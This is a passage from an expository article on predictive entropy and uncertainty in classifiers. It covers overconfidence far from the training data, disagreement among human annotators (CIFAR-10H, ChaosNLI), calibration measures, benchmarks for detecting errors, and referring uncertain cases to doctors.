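For example, if there are two labels and the top score leads by α, the top probability is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 5. The entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.06 bits, even though the input is now further from anything the network has seen. The proof requires that no two labels have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of correcting overconfidence, doesn't help, because the lead still grows without limit.

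Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident in its classification. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs exceeded the maximum pixel value and were no longer valid images, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary photographs.

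Even so, the same networks were often confident about valid but unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's average top probability was 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on noise. By Fano's inequality, with ten labels, the average entropy for house numbers can be at most 1.36 bits, well below the maximum of 3.32. The MNIST network's average top probability was 0.65 on images of clothes and 0.82 on handwritten letters.

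Low entropy far from the training data isn't inevitable. Hein and colleagues prove that a different kind of network, whose scores depend on distance to the training examples, gives nearly uniform predictions far from them. They also trained ordinary networks to give uniform predictions on noise and on slightly altered versions of it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average top probability on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without increasing the error rate on familiar images. For one trained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other categories, the average stayed at 0.76. Entropy on unfamiliar images thus depends partly on the network's design and training, and it can differ greatly between two classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar images.

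### What artificial tasks cannot show

These experiments can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't show how common it is. Dai and colleagues chose the acceptance rule, the frequency of each factor and the size of the random adjustment. Doubling the chance of a non-zero adjustment raises the Bayes error for complete peer-review memos from 3.4% to 6.7%, and neither figure is an estimate for a real conference. Similarly, the 60-to-1 mixture of digits shows what heavy ambiguity does to entropy, but not how ambiguous a hospital's scans are.

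The benchmark's memos are also simpler than real documents. They use fixed phrases so that the text contains exactly the information in the visible factors, which keeps the probabilities exact. A real review might hint at an unstated opinion through its tone, and nobody could list all the hidden states that fit it. Both tasks have only two outcomes, so they can't test the cases with three or more labels in which entropy ranks predictions differently from the chance of error.

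## Human disagreement and predictions that should be spread out

Real photographs and sentences don't come with exact label probabilities, as simulated tasks do. The nearest substitute is to have many people label the same item and treat their vote shares as an estimate of its true label distribution. Researchers call disagreement among competent annotators about the same item human label variation. When annotators disagree a lot about an item, a classifier that spreads its probability over several labels may be giving the right prediction.

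### A photograph that could be a cat or a dog

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that 60% of annotators call the animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. A classifier has to predict what the next annotator will say:

| Prediction (cat, dog) | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 40% |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 2.67 | 40% |
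| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.97 | 1.09 | 60% |

The prediction (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 0.01 bits when the annotator says "cat" but 6.64 bits when she says "dog", which happens 40% of the time. Its expected loss is nearly three times that of (0.6, 0.4), although both have the same top label and are wrong equally often. The extra 1.70 bits are the divergence term in the log-loss identity. The prediction (0.4, 0.6) also matches the annotators' entropy, although it gives the wrong label the higher probability.

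Many datasets would record this photograph simply as "cat". Against that single label, (0.6, 0.4) has a log loss of 0.74 bits and (0.99, 0.01) has a log loss of 0.01, so the more confident prediction now scores better. Training or testing on majority labels therefore favours confident predictions even when annotators disagree.

### Fifty votes per photograph

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected human judgments on all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Each of their 2,571 participants sorted 200 images into the ten categories. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per image. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so people disagree about them more than about sharp photographs. Even so, most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images.

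They then trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either the original single labels or the human vote shares. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images outside this set, the vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut average log loss from 0.7 to 0.5. The gains were larger on less familiar pictures, such as zebras that the network should label "horse". Accuracy there rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, and log loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Training on vote shares made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

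Any method that softens the labels might have had this effect. To check, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the usual 50,000 images and trained them further in several ways. One alternative was mixup, which blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so it gives soft labels without any human information. These are the average log losses for one of the networks, VGG:

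| Further training | Human votes | Original labels | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Original single labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average vote shares of each category | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Vote shares of each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Training on each image's vote shares gave the closest match to human votes, so the details of the disagreement on each image did matter. The lowest possible figure in that column is the average entropy of the votes, not zero. Drawing one random vote each time an image came up in training worked about as well, with a figure of 0.35, which is what the log-loss identity would suggest.

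On the original labels, however, VGG did no better with vote shares than with single labels, and another network, DenseNet, did slightly worse (0.17 against 0.14). A blurred photograph shows one particular animal, and the share of people who call it a cat isn't quite the same as the share of similar photographs that show a cat. The vote shares still helped VGG on the new test images, which also have single labels.

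Peterson and colleagues also tested the networks on images with small changes designed to fool them. On the changed images, networks trained further on vote shares had roughly half the log loss of those trained on single labels, and five of the eight were more accurate.

### A hundred votes per sentence pair

In natural language inference, an annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items to make the ChaosNLI dataset. About two-thirds of the items come from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, and for each of these only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. The rest are the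 whole development set of αNLI, a task in which annotators choose which of two events better explains how a short story ends.

Because of this selection, the SNLI and MNLI parts exaggerate how common disagreement is. Entropy in the SNLI part averaged 0.80, apparently in bits. In a pilot on 100 SNLI items with unanimous original votes, it averaged 0.31, which is the entropy of a split of about 94 to 6. The αNLI items were not selected this way, and their entropies had a U-shaped distribution, with most items either nearly unanimous or heavily disputed.

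Items with the same three-to-two vote can have very different distributions of opinion. The original annotators voted three to two for entailment on two SNLI items, and each item later received 100 new votes. The item asking whether a person gliding with a parachute is falling to safety received 50 new votes for entailment and 50 for neutral. The item asking whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music received 93 for neutral. Overall, the new majority differed from the old label for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items.

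Nie and colleagues compared the vote shares with the predictive distributions of nine language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, trained on ordinary single labels. Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint and is 0 when they are identical. For a human comparison, a second group of 100 annotators labelled 200 items from each part.

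| Prediction | SNLI | MNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares of a second group of 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Closest of the nine models | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Equal probabilities for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

On the MNLI items, giving every label the same probability came slightly closer to the distribution of people's labels than any of the nine models did. Accuracy was a poor guide to closeness. BERT-base came closest of the models but had the second-lowest accuracy.

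Model accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because when annotators split evenly on an item, its majority label is close to random. On MNLI, even the second group of annotators matched the first group's majority only 86% of the time.

### Why a few votes understate entropy

Entropy calculated from a few votes is too low on average, as the simulated memos with two labels each showed. With one vote per item it is always zero. Write p for the true label distribution and p̂ for the shares in n independent votes. Because p̂ averages out to p, the average of −Σ p̂ᵢ log pᵢ is H(p). Splitting that quantity into an entropy and a divergence gives

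H(p) − average of H(p̂) = average of KL(p̂‖p)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the estimate is biased low. When p̂ is close to p, the divergence in nats is about half of Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, and the average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The average shortfall is therefore about

Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (2n) = (K − 1) / (2n) nats

where K counts only the labels with some chance of occurring. For three labels and 100 votes, as in most of ChaosNLI, the shortfall is about 0.01 nats, which is negligible. With five votes it is about 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits. For CIFAR-10H it is about 0.09 nats if all ten labels are plausible and 0.01 if only two are. The approximation is poor for very small n: for the 50/50 memos with two labels each, it gives a shortfall of 0.36 bits instead of 0.5.

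This bias can make a correct model look too uncertain. The entropy of five votes on the blurred photograph would average 0.80 bits, which is lower than the 0.97 bits of a classifier that correctly predicted (0.6, 0.4).

### Calibration against a majority label

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by top probability and comparing each bin's average top probability with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) objects to using this measure with majority labels on items where annotators disagree.

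Suppose annotators split 60/40 in favour of "cat" on each of 1,000 photographs. If the majority label counts as correct, a classifier that answers "cat" is always right. Its calibration error is 0.4 if it predicts (0.6, 0.4) for every photograph, but only 0.01 if it predicts (0.99, 0.01).

Baan and colleagues showed the same effect on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. A hypothetical classifier that output the exact vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa. Its error was 0.25 because the majority label received 75% of the votes on average.

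The title goes further than the argument, because the problem comes from using the majority label as the test label. If the test label for each item were one randomly chosen annotator's vote, a classifier that outputs the vote shares would be calibrated. Baan and colleagues instead propose comparing each prediction with the votes on the same item, using the difference in entropy, the ranking of the labels, and the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between labels to make the two distributions equal.

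Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant, looked less effective in these comparisons. It reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average total variation distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer predictions were very poor afterwards, but fewer were nearly perfect too, because one constant can't spread the predictions for disputed items without also spreading those for clear ones.

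The later position paper *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that some researchers want a model's predictive distribution to show how likely the model is to be wrong, while others want the same distribution to show how people would divide over the answer. If a model gives equal probabilities to every answer, a user can't tell whether all the answers are plausible or the prediction is untrustworthy.

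Baan and colleagues suggest using the predictive distribution to represent human label variation and estimating model error separately, for example with an ensemble, a second model trained to predict mistakes, or a measure of distance from the training data. They point out that ordinary training may not teach a network human variation well, because most training items have only one label.

### How closely recent models match people

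Most tasks don't have repeated votes, and *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives preferences between chatbot answers as an example. Language models that could predict disagreement without training on it would therefore be useful.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured answer probabilities on ChaosNLI for seven open models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) between these probabilities and human votes was lower after the reasoning than before it in 19 of 21 comparisons. After reasoning, it ranged from 0.072 to 0.083 on MNLI, 0.115 to 0.127 on SNLI, and 0.080 to 0.095 on αNLI.

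Nie and colleagues measured how far a prediction of equal probabilities, which ignores the sentences, was from people's judgments. Squaring their distances for comparison with those figures gives about 0.09, 0.15 and 0.10. If both studies used the same logarithm, the reasoning models were only modestly closer to people than that prediction.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in divergence, compared with 83% for the choice of model. The text therefore largely determined which answer ranked first, but the distribution of the remaining probability depended mostly on the model. These results may not hold for the strongest current models, which the study didn't include.

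Another way to get a distribution is to count the votes of several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine models' votes with human votes on 1,000 ChaosNLI items. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.19 for the third of items with the lowest human entropy and 0.35 for the third with the highest. Some increase would occur even with nine randomly chosen people, whose votes would be about 0.08 away from the true shares on a 90/10 item and 0.14 away on a 50/50 item. The models' distances are more than twice as large, which fits the paper's explanation that the models tend to give the same answer.

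Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put a number on this problem by asking how many random human votes would match people's vote shares as well as a panel of models does. If the true shares are h, the expected squared distance between h and the shares in m independent votes is

(1 − Σ hᵢ²) / m

For the blurred photograph this is 0.48/m. If every member of a panel says "cat", the panel's squared distance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the panel is worth 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 human votes, however many members it has. In the experiment, 32 models were worth 2.3 human votes on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more similar models would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

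Training on annotators' disagreement can bring a model's predictions considerably closer to human votes. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a method that preserves this disagreement during training. On ChaosNLI, it reduced the Jensen–Shannon measure to 0.181, from 0.477 with a conventional method. Compared with the model before conventional training, the conventional method generally improved classification but moved the predicted distributions further from human votes. Sharp predictions on disputed sentences therefore come at least partly from the training method.

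### Carelessness, instructions and missing context

Annotators may disagree because some weren't paying attention, so both studies checked for this. Peterson and colleagues showed each participant an obvious image after every 20 trials and excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. Nie and colleagues used a stricter process, first collecting 50 votes on each of a set of easy items and keeping those with more than 95% agreement. Candidates had to answer five of these correctly to start work, then pass a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% or who missed four checks in a row. For SNLI and MNLI, 40% of candidates failed the entry test.

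Some carelessness remained, as annotators' accuracy on the easy items levelled off at about 92%. If 8% of votes on a perfectly clear item are slips, its measured entropy will be at least 0.40 bits, more than the pilot's average of 0.31 bits on unanimous SNLI items. Low but non-zero entropy in human votes may therefore reflect only slips, but an 8% error rate can't produce a 50/50 split.

The small distances between the two groups of annotators also suggest that the differences between items are stable. Random clicking would add similar spread to every item, so it can't explain why one item repeatedly splits people and another doesn't. But comparing the groups can't rule out unclear instructions, because both worked on the same task. For example, whether headphones imply music depends on how strictly an annotator reads "definitely correct". Dai and colleagues likewise caution that reference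 probabilities from human votes can depend on how researchers collect them.

One remedy is to write more precise instructions. Baan and colleagues discuss two kinds of guidelines: those that ask annotators for their own views and those that prescribe one reading. Under the second kind, disagreement counts as error, and a model should learn the prescribed answer. Another remedy is to use a statistical model of annotator error, which estimates the hidden correct label while allowing for mistakes. Such models suit tasks with one correct answer, but Li and colleagues distinguish estimating that answer from predicting the vote shares. If two readings of a sentence are both reasonable, a method that assumes one correct answer will treat some reasonable votes as mistakes.

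Disagreement can also come from differences between groups of people. Suppose 60% of annotators come from a region where everyone uses a word in one sense, and 40% from a region where everyone uses it in another. The votes split (0.6, 0.4) overall, but no annotator finds the word ambiguous, and a model given the annotator's region could predict each vote with certainty. Similarly, if annotators disagree about a blurred image, their disagreement is a poor guide to how spread out the predictions should be for a model that also has a sharp version.

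No method yet reliably separates all these causes. Baan and colleagues note that an annotation error is hard even to define when several labels are plausible, and that existing tools for finding such errors mostly assume a single correct label.

### Appropriate and needless spread

For a second photograph, 98% of annotators choose the label "cat". The best prediction is (0.98, 0.02), with an expected log loss of 0.14 bits. A classifier that predicts (0.6, 0.4) has an expected loss of 0.75 bits. That prediction was exactly right for the blurred photograph. Its entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases, but most of the spread is unnecessary for the second photograph.

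A prediction can be needlessly spread out and still be the best one the model can make with the information it has. As with the X-ray scans, if a network can't distinguish the two photographs and they appear equally often, its best prediction for both is the average of their probabilities, (0.79, 0.21). This is too spread out for the clear photograph and not spread out enough for the blurred one.

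Human votes can also be needlessly spread out. Suppose laypeople split evenly over whether a skin mark is dangerous, while dermatologists looking at the same picture all agree that it is harmless. The votes have an entropy of 1 bit because the laypeople lack knowledge. A well-informed diagnostic model should give a sharp prediction here, even if the picture is hard for most people and models. An even split would be right only for a model meant to predict what laypeople think.

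The average distance between a model's predictions and human votes doesn't always reveal needless spread. On αNLI, the nine models' average divergence from the votes ranged from 0.83 to 3.80, while assigning equal probabilities gave 0.41. This measure penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a prediction with no information about the item scored better than all nine models, even though people largely agreed about many of the items. The item-by-item difference in entropy that Baan and colleagues propose would reveal the needless spread, because it is positive whenever the model's distribution is more spread out than the votes.

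An error detector that uses only entropy flags a spread-out prediction whether or not the spread is appropriate. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that language models' uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers.

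## Tests of entropy as a warning of errors in classifiers

Tests of error detection measure how well entropy ranks a classifier's mistakes above its correct answers, which matters to anyone who plans to check the highest-entropy predictions by hand. Most of these tests use one label per item, so they can't show whether a spread-out prediction was justified.

### How the tests work

A researcher runs the classifier on labelled inputs that it didn't see in training, computes the entropy of each prediction and sorts the predictions from lowest to highest. Here is an invented example with ten predictions:

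| Position | Entropy (bits) | Answer | Error rate if the classifier answers only down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.10 | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.15 | Wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 0.30 | Right | 25% |
| 5 | 0.45 | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.60 | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Wrong | 29% |
| 8 | 0.95 | Right | 25% |
| 9 | 1.10 | Right | 22% |
| 10 | 1.40 | Wrong | 30% |

Pairing each of the three wrong predictions with each of the seven correct ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong prediction has the higher entropy in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/21, or about 0.67.

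The last column describes selective prediction, in which the classifier answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. The share of inputs it answers is the coverage, and its error rate on those inputs is the risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which researchers often summarise by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. In this example the area is the average of the last column, 0.20. A perfect ranking would put the three mistakes at the bottom and give an area of 0.06, while a random ranking would average 0.30.

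*Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) draws the best possible risk-coverage curve for an image classifier with 84% accuracy. Risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 84%, then rises because mistakes have to be included. The area under that curve is about 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a useless score. The paper prefers this curve to AUROC, partly on the grounds that AUROC assumes equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but that seems mistaken. If every correct prediction in the example occurred twice, the error rate would fall from 30% to 18%, but the AUROC would still be 0.67. AUROC does, however, leave out how many mistakes there are.

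AURC's own weakness is that it depends heavily on the few most confident predictions. Moving the mistake in row 3 up to row 1 would raise the AURC from 0.20 to 0.35 but lower the AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.57. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore also uses a variant, AUGRC, which counts undetected mistakes as a share of all inputs instead of the answered ones. The same change would raise the AUGRC from 0.13 to 0.15.

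### How well uncertainty scores find mistakes

The usual baseline for these tests comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), which used the top probability rather than entropy. On image, text and speech tasks, correct predictions tended to have higher top probabilities than wrong ones, even though the probabilities were a poor guide to how often the network was right.

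Later methods have had trouble beating this baseline. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), by Jaeger and colleagues, compared many of them by AURC, using two types of network and test sets that included tissue scans, wildlife photographs, corrupted images and images from new categories. No method did better than the top probability across a realistic range of conditions. The top probability, either from one network or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best everywhere except on images from new categories, where every answer the network could give is wrong.

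Entropy also does much better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. In *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2024) report results for the entropy of conventionally trained networks, averaged over dropout passes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 on ImageNet, 0.77 on CIFAR-100, 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on photographs of house numbers.

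*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It compares 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, 18 of which could be run on ImageNet, with up to 14 ways of turning each method's output into a single score. Most methods had an AUROC for detecting errors within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Newer methods did no better than ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

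Selective prediction also worked well. The ordinary network was 78.5% accurate on all images, and its accuracy averaged over every level of coverage was above 91%. All but one of the other methods also exceeded 91%. A perfect ranking would have given the ordinary network an average of about 97.5%, so its uncertainty score achieved at least two-thirds of the possible gain.

The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. It detected mildly corrupted images best, but it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones on clean images.

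Evidential networks, which output a second-order distribution directly, had clearly higher AUROCs than the other methods. They were also less accurate, and they lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from every method. AUROC compares a classifier's mistakes only with its own correct answers, so a classifier can get a high AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot.

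The exact figures may not hold for current classifiers, because the networks tested are older designs. The ImageNet tests, for example, all used ResNet-50, which dates from the mid-2010s. But the 2026 vegetation study described earlier shows that weak separation still occurs.

### Entropy against top probability and mutual information

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared scores computed from the same predictions. For an ensemble of five networks on clean ImageNet images, the top probability of the averaged prediction detected errors best, followed by expected entropy, predictive entropy and mutual information. Entropy depends partly on how probability is spread over the other 999 labels, which doesn't affect whether the top one is right.

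The result for mutual information also makes sense, because mutual information is zero when networks agree on a 50/50 prediction, even though they are still wrong half the time.

By contrast, all three measures did almost equally well for HET-XL, a network that predicts how noisy its own internal features are for each image. The top probability was again slightly ahead of predictive entropy, which was ahead of mutual information. On the most heavily corrupted images, predictive entropy did slightly better than the top probability. The top probability is therefore the safer default for finding wrong labels, though entropy may be only slightly worse.

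Mucsányi and colleagues used the same experiments to test whether expected entropy and mutual information measure different things, as their usual names, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, imply. They ranked the ImageNet images by each quantity and correlated the two rankings. The rankings largely agreed, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for the 12 methods that produce both quantities. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12.

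Some correlation would occur even with perfect measures, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks have had less practice with them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the entropy of human labels with a measure of how much each method's predictions varied, and got at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance, so the dataset can't be the whole reason for values near 0.9.

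Expected entropy didn't do its intended job especially well either. Across nearly all methods, the best available score had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of human labels, although ties in the human data made a correlation of 1 impossible. Expected entropy was almost always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted images, though mutual information is supposed to be the better measure for that task. For these networks, calling one part of predictive entropy "chance" and the other "ignorance" adds little to what the total already shows.

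### Confident errors and uncertain correct answers

Using entropy as a warning requires a threshold. The warning fails when the classifier is wrong with entropy below the threshold (a confident error) or right with entropy above it (an uncertain correct answer). In the ten-prediction example, a threshold of 0.7 bits gives one confident error and two uncertain correct answers.

Mendes and colleagues chose thresholds on separate validation data and reported the combined rate of the two failures. For comparison, the last column gives the lower of the totals from flagging no predictions and flagging all of them, regardless of entropy. This total follows from the error rates.

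| Dataset | Error rate | Both failures, using entropy | Both failures, ignoring entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.3% | 25.1% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.6% | 20.6% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| House numbers | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.7% |

Entropy nearly halved the total on ImageNet but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, although its score for separating right from wrong answers was higher on CIFAR-10 (0.87 against 0.81). Correct answers on CIFAR-10 outnumber mistakes by about nine to one, so even if only a small share of them have high entropy, they can outnumber the mistakes that a threshold catches.

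On CIFAR-10, 90.5% of predictions were either confident and right or uncertain and wrong. That is only slightly better than the 89.7% that would result from treating every prediction as confident, since the classifier is right that often. The threshold may still be useful, because the total counts confident errors and uncertain correct predictions as equally bad, whereas a doctor may gladly review several correct diagnoses to catch one mistake.

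### What happens when the inputs change

In an earlier example, adding easy photographs to a batch of hard ones raised the AUROC of entropy. The Mahalanobis results show the same effect in real data. The method barely detected errors on clean ImageNet images, but it did better when Mucsányi and colleagues mixed in corrupted ones, because it can recognise corruption and networks make more mistakes on corrupted images.

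To see how large this effect can be, suppose half of the test images are clean, with a 20% error rate, and half are corrupted, with a 50% error rate. A score that detects only whether an image is corrupted has an AUROC of 0.66 for error detection on the mixture, but 0.5 on either half alone, so it would not help a hospital whose scans are all clean.

Conversely, AUROC can stay the same while the classifier becomes much less safe. As corruption increased, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of mistakes and 10% of correct answers. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs, 10% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If its error rate rises to 75% and the threshold still flags the same shares, 57% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

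AUROC can also fall as corruption increases, as it did along with accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mendes and colleagues likewise found that adding noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced the AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy from 0.87 to 0.68. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of training images may explain the difference between the two datasets. They also found that the methods that did best on one dataset often weren't the best on the other, so a hospital or laboratory needs to test an uncertainty score on its own inputs.

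### Training that raises entropy on mistakes

If entropy doesn't track mistakes well enough, one can train the network so that it does. This is the idea behind the method that Mendes and colleagues propose, Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training (EUAT). It starts with a network already trained in the usual way and sorts the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Because there are usually more right than wrong, it keeps only a random selection of the right ones, so that the two groups are the same size. Training then continues with a different loss for each group:

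wrong examples: log loss − predictive entropy

right examples: log loss + predictive entropy

Lowering the loss during training pushes entropy up on mistakes and down on correct answers, while the log loss still rewards giving probability to the recorded label. The method sorts the examples again after each pass because the network's answers change.

The results were mostly better than with conventional training:

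| Dataset | Separation of right and wrong, conventional | Separation, EUAT | Both failures, conventional | Both failures, EUAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.88 | 25.1% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 20.6% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| House numbers | 0.84 | 0.93 | 4.4% | 4.0% |

EUAT also achieved better separation than a five-network ensemble in all four cases, though the ensemble had slightly fewer total failures on CIFAR-10. Mendes and colleagues note that the gains were largest where the network made more mistakes, because EUAT then has more misclassified examples to train on.

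EUAT's gain on ImageNet may be smaller for a network that is already well trained. The conventionally trained ResNet-50 in this comparison was wrong on 51.3% of images, while the one Mucsányi and colleagues trained was wrong on 21.5%. EUAT reduced the error rate to 43.9%, still about twice as high as theirs.

A more basic problem is that the added entropy terms can stop the outputs from being label probabilities. Log loss alone is lowest on average when the outputs match the true probabilities. Suppose 1,000 training photographs have a true distribution of 70% dog and 30% wolf, and a network answers "dog" for all of them. The loss adds entropy for the 700 it gets right and subtracts entropy for the 300 it gets wrong, which leaves a net penalty on entropy. The probability of "dog" that minimises the total loss is then about 0.79, not 0.7.

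Making the groups the same size has the opposite effect. If these were the only training photographs, EUAT would keep the 300 wrong ones and 300 of the right ones. The entropy terms would cancel, and the network would train on equal numbers of dogs and wolves, so the best probability would be 0.5.

In practice, calibration was no worse than with conventional training. The expected calibration error fell from 0.235 to 0.162 on CIFAR-100 and was nearly the same on ImageNet (0.224 and 0.223). But an error of 0.22 is large, and this measure covers only the top probability, averaged over many predictions.

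Another experiment gives more direct evidence. Mendes and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs as showing a cat or not, then reversed every answer whose entropy was above a threshold. If the networks' probabilities were correct, reversing answers could never reduce the expected number of mistakes, because a network always chooses a label to which it gives a probability of at least 0.5. Reversing them raised the error rate from 15.2% to 22.1% with conventional training, but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.9% with EUAT.

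Unless that fall is due to chance, more than half of the reversed answers had been wrong, so the network was giving the higher probability to the less likely label. Its entropy had become a better warning of mistakes but a less accurate description of how likely each label was. That may suit someone who only wants to find mistakes, but anyone using the probabilities to weigh up treatments should check them first and recalibrate them if necessary.

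The comparison with conventional training is less certain than the result for EUAT. Once the uncertain answers are reversed, the remaining mistakes are the confident errors and the answers that were uncertain but correct, so the new error rate should equal the combined rate of the two. These figures match for EUAT, at 13.9%, but are 22.1% and 15.5% for conventional training, which suggests they come from different thresholds or different saved versions of the network.

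### Sending uncertain cases to a person

In medicine, the usual proposal is to let the classifier handle low-entropy cases and send the rest to a doctor. Based on the figures quoted earlier from *Multi-Scale Attention Networks with Feature Refinement for Medical Item Classification*, a threshold of 0.4 would send about 250 of every 1,000 cases to a doctor. The classifier would be more than 93% accurate on the other 750, which could still leave about 50 mistakes that nobody reviews.

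Sending a random quarter of cases to a doctor would also catch some mistakes, so the benefit of using entropy is the number of additional mistakes it catches. Ranking cases by top probability might catch more than entropy does for the same amount of the doctor's time.

The benefit of referring uncertain cases to a person also depends on how accurate that person is on them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of 200 referred cases. A specialist who is wrong on 5% of them would prevent 70 mistakes, but one who is wrong on 35% would prevent only 10.

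Astronomy provides some evidence that people and classifiers struggle with the same cases. New radio telescopes record far more galaxies than astronomers can sort by eye, and the largest sets labelled with the two standard galaxy types contain only about a thousand images. Some of these labels include the human labeller's confidence. Mohan and colleagues found that their network's predictions varied more across plausible weight settings when the labeller had been less sure of the galaxy's type. They measured variance instead of entropy, but a rule that referred high-variance galaxies to astronomers would tend to send them the ones they also find hardest.

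They also found that shrinking the network by removing weights affected the calibration of its uncertainty differently for the two types of galaxy. With a threshold chosen for the original network, the smaller network may therefore refer too many galaxies of one type and too few of the other.

Referral also makes confident errors hard to notice. If a doctor looks only at high-entropy cases, the clinic learns the classifier's error rate only on those cases. To find the rate for the rest, it would have to check a random sample of low-entropy cases as well. If that rate is 7%, a sample of 200 should contain about 14 mistakes.

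Even complete follow-up of the referred cases couldn't show whether their high entropy was justified. Each patient has only one outcome, so truly ambiguous cases would produce the same records as a mixture of clear cases with different outcomes, as with the X-ray scans.

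## Language models and questions with several valid answers

The classifiers in the error-detection tests chose from a fixed list of labels. A language model answering in free text has no such list, so computing its predictive entropy requires first deciding what counts as a label. Many questions also have more than one right answer, and it may be correct for a model to spread its probability over all of them.

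### From tokens to meanings

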